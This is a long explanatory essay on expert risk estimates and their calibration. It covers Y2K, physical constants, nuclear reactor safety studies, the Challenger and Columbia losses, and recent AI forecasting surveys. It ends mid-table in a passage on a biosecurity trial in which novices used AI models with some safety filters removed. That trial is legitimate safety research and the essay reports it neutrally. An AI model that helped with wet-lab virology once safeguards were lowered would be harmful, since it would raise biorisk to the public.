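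Logan's explanation is reasonable for Vietnam but not for Italy, where, as Quiggin points out, computers were everywhere. If anything, countries with older software should have had more trouble. The committee's explanation about shared tools and late repairs is better. Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other people's work, Australia should have done the same. That may be true of Australia, but not every country could have done it, because somebody had to write the repairs first. Italy's experience is good evidence that a country could start late and spend much less, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if software suppliers and large banks everywhere had also done little.

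The two effects combined at Cambridge University. Some of its expensive equipment, including medical scanners, would have failed without software patches, but the manufacturers supplied these in time. The university replaced systems that couldn't be patched, such as burglar alarms and electronic locks. Anderson thought that none of these failures would have been catastrophic; staff could have fitted an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. He judged that the university would have been little worse off if it had done nothing, but this assumes that the manufacturers would still have supplied their patches.

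Small businesses are a good test of whether simple organisations could wait for failures and then fix them. Most could return to paper for a while; Anderson's department wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month. The President's Council, which coordinated the American effort, suggested that small firms might have had failures and fixed them too quickly for anyone to notice. Quiggin reasonably takes this as evidence that waiting worked, but it is not evidence that a bank could have waited, because rewriting a large bank's central software can take years and its customers would not wait that long for their money.

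Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner had expected about 35% of all failures to occur that year, which would leave roughly twice as many for 2000. Since no critical system had failed so far, he writes, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. His conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Even if about three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the corresponding expected number for 2000 would have been five or six. The year 1999 was also a poor test for embedded chips. Accounting programs were already handling dates in 2000, but Marcoccio expected most of the faulty chips to fail within seconds of midnight on January 1, 2000. The late-1999 chip tests were better evidence about embedded chips, and they supported Quiggin's conclusion.

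Better comparisons were possible. Anderson noticed in 1998 that his local water company was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. A researcher could have compared many such pairs, matching them by the age and type of their equipment and recording every failure, its cost and the time it took to fix. Companies could also have kept copies of their unrepaired software, run them on isolated machines with the clock set forward, and published what broke, which would have shown directly what the repairs had prevented. Many organisations had such results from their own testing but, as Anderson complained, refused to share them.

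Without such data, estimates of the waste vary widely. IDC thought the world had overspent by $70 billion, a little over a fifth of the total it estimated. Quiggin thinks most of the spending was wasted. William Daley, the American commerce secretary, said that the potential cost of "not doing anything" was far greater than the $100 billion spent, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). He may well have been right, but his remark doesn't address Quiggin's alternative, which was to do less.

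### Which warnings were sound

The people who warned that important software would fail without repairs were right. In 1986 Anderson worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software that stored years as two digits. His manager warned that it would begin to fail in 1999, first for 180-day deposits, then for 90-day deposits, and finally for ordinary accounts. The bank's leaders rejected the warning, the manager resigned, and the bank later had to spend a fortune on the repair. Tests also showed that the fault could shut down some power plants.

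The warnings to small businesses look much more like false alarms. So do the predictions that embedded chips would fail in huge numbers, because the failure rate in tests was a tiny fraction of the early projections.

The most frightening prediction was that failures would cascade, with one system bringing down others until power, banking and transport all stopped. For that to happen, many systems that others depended on had to fail at about the same time and stay broken until the alternatives ran out. By late 1999 there was evidence against each of these conditions. Failures were already occurring at different times, and surveys found that over 70% of companies had experienced one, though the public had noticed almost none. Shops could take cash if card payments failed. Electricity demand in January would leave about half of American generating capacity unused.

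Much of this evidence was not yet available in mid-1998, when Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption at 5%. That was a defensible guess, and even a much smaller chance would have justified checking the power grid. Yardeni's 70% is harder to defend because it required confidence that the repairs would fail and that the failures would spread, and there was little evidence for either.

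### Lawyers and a deadline

Some of the people raising the alarm also stood to profit from it. Anderson had seen the same thing in disaster recovery, where computer manufacturers sponsored papers claiming that firms could not survive long without their computers. In the early 1990s a bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, yet none reportedly went out of business. But commercial interest is a poor guide to who was wrong about Y2K. Gartner advised companies on the problem, and its estimate for embedded chips was one of the lowest. Quiggin himself thinks that consultants mostly amplified a fear that already existed.

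Quiggin puts more weight on blame. A manager who recommended waiting for failures would get little credit if nothing happened and might be sued if something broke, while one who recommended checking everything was safe either way, because a quiet new year would look like success. The risk of being sued was greatest in the United States and substantial in other English-speaking countries, and these countries also spent the most. This pattern fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, because ideas and news also travel quickly between countries that share a language.

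Fear of lawsuits also made it harder to find out how bad the problem was. Anderson describes British hospitals and universities all writing to the same suppliers and getting replies that lawyers had drafted to promise nothing. The government agency responsible for medical devices refused to set up a shared list of safe equipment, saying it couldn't verify the information. In an American survey that Brown and Campbell cite, 22% of firms said they were better prepared than their lawyers allowed them to say. Companies were also tempted to overstate their readiness, because customers might leave a firm that admitted it wasn't ready. To help, Congress passed a law in October 1998 that protected companies when they shared Y2K information in good faith, and another in July 1999 that discouraged frivolous lawsuits.

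The fixed date made caution more attractive. Gartner estimated that a medium-sized organisation needed 30 months to repair its critical systems, which meant starting by mid-1997, before most of the useful evidence existed. An expert who waited to be sure would have given advice too late to be useful. By 1999, when the evidence was better, many organisations had already committed their money, and experts who had become less worried struggled to get attention. Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 received huge coverage, but journalists found his later reassurance boring.

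Governments closed their Y2K programmes within months of 1 January 2000 and had little reason to ask whether they had overspent. Australia's final report on its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* still found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem had been or whether a cheaper response would have worked.

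## What larger collections of expert estimates show

Castle Bravo, Asilomar and Y2K are famous partly because their outcomes were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are surprised. That requires many judgments that can be compared with the true values. Physics has a long record of these, because physicists publish their measurements with margins of error, and later measurements show whether those margins were wide enough.

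### Measuring the constants of nature

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked physicists' margins of error for the speed of light and other fundamental constants against better measurements. If the margins were right and the errors followed a bell curve, a better measurement would land more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old value about 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that this happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

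Granger Morgan, a risk analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that for more than two decades the uncertainty range around the officially recommended speed of light did not contain the value accepted today. *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how measurements made between 1935 and 1941 converged on a figure 17 kilometres per second too low. The error was only 0.006%, but the experimenters had claimed greater accuracy than that. Historians call this convergence a bandwagon effect. Physicists will probably keep looking for a mistake while their result disagrees with everyone else's, but may stop once it agrees.

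Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analyzed a much larger set of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and counted how often the two differed by more than their combined margins of error.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs more than 2 standard deviations apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
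| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Moderate surprises were three to eight times as common as they should have been, and extreme ones were roughly 35,000 to 200,000 times as common. The laboratories in the last row disagreed the most. They measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results, so they had no consensus to follow. This makes the better agreement in other fields a little suspicious, though some of the laboratories were commercial and may simply have been less careful. Even national laboratories comparing their measurement standards differed by more than five standard deviations 6% of the time.

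Bailey gives an example of how such errors arise. For the first five years that a large collider near Geneva operated, nobody suspected that trains were affecting its measurements of a particle's mass. Current from the electric railway was leaking through the collider's beam pipe and disturbing its magnets. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not errors like this one, and experimenters cannot set an error margin for a cause that nobody has thought of.

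### Asking experts for ranges

Many risk estimates depend on judgment rather than direct measurement. In the best-known test of such judgment, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers in 1976 how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that none of the seven ranges contained it.

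If the ranges had been well calibrated and the engineers' errors unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128. But all seven were judging the same embankment, probably with similar theories, so their misses are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to seven.

Slovic and colleagues summarise experiments in which many groups gave ranges that were meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value, and Morgan counts 21 such studies with over 10,000 questions. *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* (Lin and Wang, 2009) cites research on managers who answered questions about their own fields. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 official projections of American energy demand in 1990. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compares experts' ranges for infections and deaths with the year-end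 totals.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated chance of containing the truth | Expected surprise rate | Actual surprise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven geotechnical engineers | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Participants in many experiments | 98% | 2% | 20–50% |
| Managers | 90% | 10% | 40–60% |
| Energy forecasters | 95% | 5% | nearly 50% |
| COVID-19 experts | 75% | 25% | over 50% |

The energy figure is the least reliable. The forecasters published low, middle and high projections without saying how likely the true value was to fall between the low and high ones. Analysts later assumed a 68% chance and calculated the 95% range from that. If the forecasters meant the low and high projections only as illustrations, they were less overconfident than the table suggests.

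The most useful collection for judging risk experts comes from the Technical University of Delft in the Netherlands. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels in which 521 experts gave some 67,000 judgments on subjects such as volcanoes, dams and nuclear accidents. Governments and companies had commissioned these studies to inform real decisions. Most panels also answered test questions from their own field, to which the researchers knew the answers or would soon learn them.

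Lin and Bier drew their roughly 5,000 ranges from this database and found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions. In a follow-up, Lin and Wang examined 4,562 ranges from 203 experts on 27 panels and found that they were on average 54% as wide as they should have been. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% ranges that narrow would miss the true value about 37% of the time. This conversion is rough because a few questions with very large numbers can dominate the average.

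The panels differed widely. Some gave ranges about a fifth as wide as they needed to be, while five came close to the right width, including panels on office rents, financial option prices and building temperatures. A panel on the safety of composite materials was slightly underconfident. So overprecision is common but not universal among specialists, and a surprise rate from one field is a poor guide to another.

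The test questions also differed from the questions that the sponsors cared about. Cooke and Goossens explain that a problem only needs expert judgment if nobody can measure the answer directly, so the researchers could check an expert's estimate of, say, how a chemical affects animals but not of how it affects people. Experts may do worse on the harder question, or they may be more careful with it, and we can't tell which from the database.

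Knowing more about a subject does not reliably reduce overconfidence. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) reports experiments in which experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than novices' ranges but were also narrower, so the true value fell outside them just as often. Energy forecasters' 1987 projections for 1990 were likewise generally more accurate than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, and the pattern of misses stayed the same.

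The exceptions seem to be people who get quick feedback. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters as well calibrated, and doctors as reasonably well calibrated when estimating whether patients will survive.

People who assess the risk of a disaster that has never happened get no such feedback. They often draw a fault tree, a diagram of everything that could go wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment that used a fault tree for a car that won't start. People who saw the full tree blamed about 8% of failures on "all other problems". Others saw a tree without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with around 15 years of experience were almost as easily misled.

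### Melting reactor cores

A fault tree for a nuclear reactor has many more branches than one for a car. When the American government considered commissioning one for reactors, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission went ahead in 1972, with Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, in charge of the study. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and cost about four million dollars.

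Rasmussen's team wanted to know how often a reactor's core would overheat and melt, the only way a large amount of radioactivity could escape. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which was only enough evidence to show, with 95% confidence, that melts happened less than about once every 67 reactor-years. So the team listed the ways an accident could start, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They estimated each system's chance of failing from the reliability of its parts, multiplied the chances along each path to a melt, and added up the paths.

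The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Its probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, by its own estimate, so the range ran from one per 4,000 reactor-years to one per 100,000. It also calculated that 100 reactors would give the average American a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. As with the layered arguments for collider safety, a single cause that defeats several protections at once can account for most of the risk. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled many safety systems. The operators kept the core cool by improvising.

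In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but criticised the data, the statistics and the treatment of failures with a common cause. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little risk as the study claimed. Other choices by Rasmussen's team tended to overstate the risk, because the team used cautious regulatory assumptions and did not allow for improvisation like that at Browns Ferry.

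Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. "We cannot say by how much," they added. Lewis repeated the point in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and thought Rasmussen agreed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate.

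Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* was more definite about the direction of the error, judging Rasmussen's mean estimate too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, a report from the Electric Power Research Institute concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. Critics and defenders disagreed mostly about whether the study had overstated the danger, and hardly at all about whether it had been too precise.

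In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were paying too little attention to that finding. Rasmussen's study was evidently better at identifying sources of risk than at estimating how large the risk was.

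Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three reactors melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the division looks like this:

| What we count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 per 4,000 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 per 6,700 |
| Melted cores, United States | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 per 5,000 |

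All three rates are higher than Rasmussen's central estimate, and the first is at the edge of his range. This is weaker evidence against his estimate than it looks, because even if the estimate were exactly right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and about a 22% chance of at least one in the American total of reactor-years.

People also dispute whether the worldwide figures are a fair test of Rasmussen's study, which covered American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and had no full containment building. The Fukushima reactors were of an American type, but one tsunami flooded them all, so counting them as three separate failures exaggerates the evidence. Safety rules have also changed since Three Mile Island, so an average over fifty years may overstate the risk of a reactor running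 today.

These are good reasons to separate the designs, but deciding after an accident what to leave out is risky. Every reactor that melts down will turn out to have some special weakness, so if we exclude its type each time, we can keep the accident rate for "normal" reactors close to zero no matter how many accidents happen. Someone who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the safe years of similar Soviet reactors, and explain why a nuclear engineer in 1985 would have drawn the line in the same place. The American figure avoids most of these problems, but it is based on one event and could easily be several times too high or too low.

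Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* quotes a Ukrainian minister who, two months before Chernobyl, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". Taken as a figure for each reactor, this was twice as pessimistic as Rasmussen's estimate and reasonably close to the meltdown record since, so it was less absurd than it now sounds.

### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA officially estimated the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches, according to Plous. The Challenger broke apart on the Shuttle programme's 25th mission, in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

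Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to its report. Working engineers tended to put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

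The engineers also disagreed with one another. Engineers at the company that built the main engines estimated the chance of an engine failure at one in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated one in 300. An independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. A safety officer counted past rocket failures and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 24. He thought that improvements and special care might bring the rate slightly below one in 100. NASA officials replied that a rocket carrying people had to be far more reliable than that, which treated the required reliability as evidence of the actual reliability.

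The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of those flights, the second being Columbia in 2003. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 per flight was right, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was right, it was about one in 1.1 million. Exactly two losses were roughly 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'. A modest number of trials can show which of two estimates is more accurate when they differ a thousandfold and one is high enough for failures to show up.

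The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. A later NASA analysis put the risk of the earliest flights at around one in ten, falling to about one in 90 by the end of the programme.

The decision to launch the Challenger involved a narrower judgment about whether it was too cold to launch safely. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the joints from working, and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The Shuttle launched the next morning in far colder weather, and a seal failed.

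When the commission included flights without seal damage, it found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a one in 300 chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage. The link between cold and damage had looked weak earlier because the people arguing about it were looking mainly at the flights with damage, which had taken place on warm days as well as cold ones.

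That calculation was made with hindsight. The seals were one of many known problems with the Shuttle, and temperature was one of several things that might have affected them. Anyone who checks enough combinations of problems and possible causes will find some one-in-300 patterns that mean nothing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision in detail, concluded that the managers had come to regard seal damage as acceptable because they had seen it on so many successful flights, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. That is still overconfidence, since a few near misses are poor evidence of a safety margin. But the engineers had asked only for warmer weather, and waiting for it would have done NASA little harm.

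### Counting warnings

Missed warnings and false alarms are much harder to count than core melts or lost Shuttles, because someone has to decide what qualifies. The European Environment Agency published 14 case studies in *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001 and added 20 more in a second volume in 2013. The studies cover hazards such as asbestos, which industry and governments were slow to control despite early evidence of harm.

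The failures in these volumes were real and serious, but the cases were chosen with hindsight. Some scientist has probably raised a concern about almost any widely used substance. Historians look for the old paper and call it an early warning only if the substance turns out to be deadly. Without knowing how many similar papers were wrong, we can't say how strongly the authorities should have reacted to the ones that were right.

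Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms accepted only four as genuine. That is under 5%, but the percentage depends on which cases are counted. About a third of the 88 were real risks, so false alarms make up about 12% of the cases that science had settled as either real risks or false alarms. Another third were still unsettled, and if all of those proved harmless, false alarms would rise to nearly 40% of the 88.

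The main objection is that their standard of proof favours finding few false alarms, because it is usually easier to show that something causes harm than that it doesn't. Congress required a warning label on saccharin in 1977, after it caused cancer in rats, and kept the requirement until 2000.

For example, suppose critics list 60 warnings, of which 30 are right and 30 are wrong. Within a few decades, researchers confirm 24 of the real hazards but clear only six of the harmless products. A reviewer who counted only the settled cases would conclude that 20% of the warnings were false, when in fact 50% were.

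Hansen and Tickner had a reason to be strict. Companies often declare a hazard disproved long before the evidence supports them, and a looser standard would have accepted many of those claims. But the strict standard also made Hansen and Tickner more likely to reject claims that were correct.

### Do the errors lean one way?

The collections don't show that experts generally understate or overstate danger, so they don't support adjusting expert estimates up or down.

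COVID-19 infected and killed many more people by the end of the year than most of the surveyed experts had predicted. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts had expected the outbreak to be worse than it was. In both cases, the experts gave ranges that were too narrow.

Forecasts about technology and business are just as mixed. In 2009 and 2010, seven energy experts gave probabilities for the price of solar electricity in 2030. Morgan shows that by 2019 the actual price had fallen below anything they had considered possible. Financial analysts, by contrast, have tended to be too optimistic about companies' earnings. Industrial hygienists estimated average chemical exposures in factories fairly well, but substantially overestimated the typical worker's exposure.

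We also can't count the cases to learn whether experts more often understate or overstate risks, because people collected them for different reasons. The Shuttle estimates are famous because a Shuttle exploded. If it had landed safely, the engineers and managers could have held the same views, but Feynman would not have gone looking for them. The European Environment Agency wanted lessons about delay, and Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about overregulation. The Delft panels come closest to a neutral sample, but most of their questions concern quantities for which a higher answer is not always more alarming, such as how fast particles settle out of the air.

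The wording of a question may also affect experts' estimates. Friedman found that national security officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they gave too much credence to statements that turned out to be untrue. If risk experts share this habit, they may overstate the danger when asked whether a reactor will fail and understate it when asked whether it will run safely.

Overprecision can make a risk look too small even if experts' best guesses are too high as often as they are too low. Rasmussen's estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. If the true rate is equally likely to be above or below that, with a 90% range of a factor of 5 either way and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of the possible rates is about one per 12,000 reactor-years. This is higher than the best guess because a rate five times higher raises the average far more than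 a rate five times lower lowers it. If the range should have been a factor of 25 either way, the average would be about one per 3,000 reactor-years.

The best guess is the same in both cases, but someone deciding whether to build the reactor should plan for about four times as many accidents in the second. A wider range doesn't change the average, though, if the quantity's errors are symmetrical in ordinary units. And if the best guess was too high, as Science Applications argued Rasmussen's was, correcting it could lower the average by more than the wider range raises it. The case for widening experts' ranges is strong in most of the fields where anyone has checked, but whether and which way to move the middle of the range depends on evidence about the particular risk.

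## Forecasts about AI compared with what happened

Many forecasts about AI can be checked within a few years, whereas nuclear engineers waited decades to learn how often reactor cores melt. Since 2022, researchers have been collecting AI forecasts in advance, with deadlines and exact conditions. Most are about how well AI systems will do on tests. A few are about what people will manage to do with the systems, and these have turned out quite differently from the forecasts about tests.

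### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of these subjects. They answered 172 questions, ranging from the price of hydrogen to the risk of human extinction.

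The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. Participants forecast alone at first and then argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The superforecasters began and ended with much lower estimates of the danger from AI than the experts. It is therefore unlikely that the two groups disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, though the result doesn't show which group was right. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

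By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
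| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 by the experts'. But the results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. The forecasters' errors were therefore closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, as with the seven geotechnical engineers who misjudged the same embankment.

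The superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

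In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these algorithms. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not outperform the trend algorithm.

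The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the short-run questions would help show whose long-run estimates to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risks. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, so the organisers could have missed a weak correlation. There is also little reason to expect a strong one, because predicting what AI will be able to do is a different task from judging how likely it is to cause harm.

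Some of the remaining questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Two Millennium problems

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel consists of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and the Institute also surveys superforecasters and the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). One early question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution to each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and mathematicians had since solved only one.

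In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered a LEAP survey question about how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of these problems. Their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters gave similar answers.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next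 day with several checking programs.

These events show that AI could do what LEAP had asked about, more than a year before the first deadline. But they don't yet settle the forecast, because its terms require more than a correct proof. The Clay Institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. To decide whether the help was substantial, LEAP will ask five mathematicians whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. If there is no credible report by 31 December 2027, the answer for that date is "No".

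Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote that he found the proof "working with Claude". He also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The five mathematicians could still have a hard decision to make, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still working through.

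The Clay Mathematics Institute may also take its time. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The Institute's rules allow a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. This rules out a prize for either problem before the end of 2027. However, LEAP's terms mention a report that a solution exists, not a prize, so the Institute could still satisfy them in time.

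The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, read the terms more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he thought the two-year rule made success by 2027 almost impossible. He put the chance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 (about twice the panel's median), and 80% for 2040.

The Brier scores for the 2027 forecasts will depend on which answer LEAP decides on, even though AI's mathematical ability is the same in either case. If LEAP decides on "Yes", the panel's 10% forecast will score 0.81 and Mayland's 2% forecast will score 0.96, where 1 is the worst possible. If it decides on "No", they will score 0.01 and 0.0004.

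The forecasters' written reasons are a better guide to what they misunderstood. Some gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and the new proofs are not evidence against those forecasts. Others thought AI systems lacked the necessary creativity. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

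Many of those who gave high probabilities cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis said his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it instead, about two months after his longer estimate, but his forecast was much more accurate than most of the panel's. Some forecasters had dismissed his statement because it came from a company. As with Gartner's estimate for embedded chips, commercial interest was a poor guide to which forecasts were wrong, though one good forecast doesn't show that Hassabis is generally reliable.

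The surprises continued after the first solution. Williams reports that in a later LEAP survey, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. This proof alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but it is another miss in the same direction.

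### How long a task AI can finish

LEAP also asked about AI systems' time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system's success rate drops to a chosen level. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

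When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

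The forecasts were for the longest time horizon of the year, which can only go up. Within three weeks it had passed the public's median forecast, and it had more than seven months left to grow the further 10% needed to reach the experts' median. Developers have released stronger models since, so all three medians were probably too low. The forecasters had expected fast progress, with the time horizon at least doubling in about eight months, but it doubled in 18 days.

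### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

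In the second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with such a model. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to both the internet and leading AI models without some of the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks.

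While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions when they planned the trial.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
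|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
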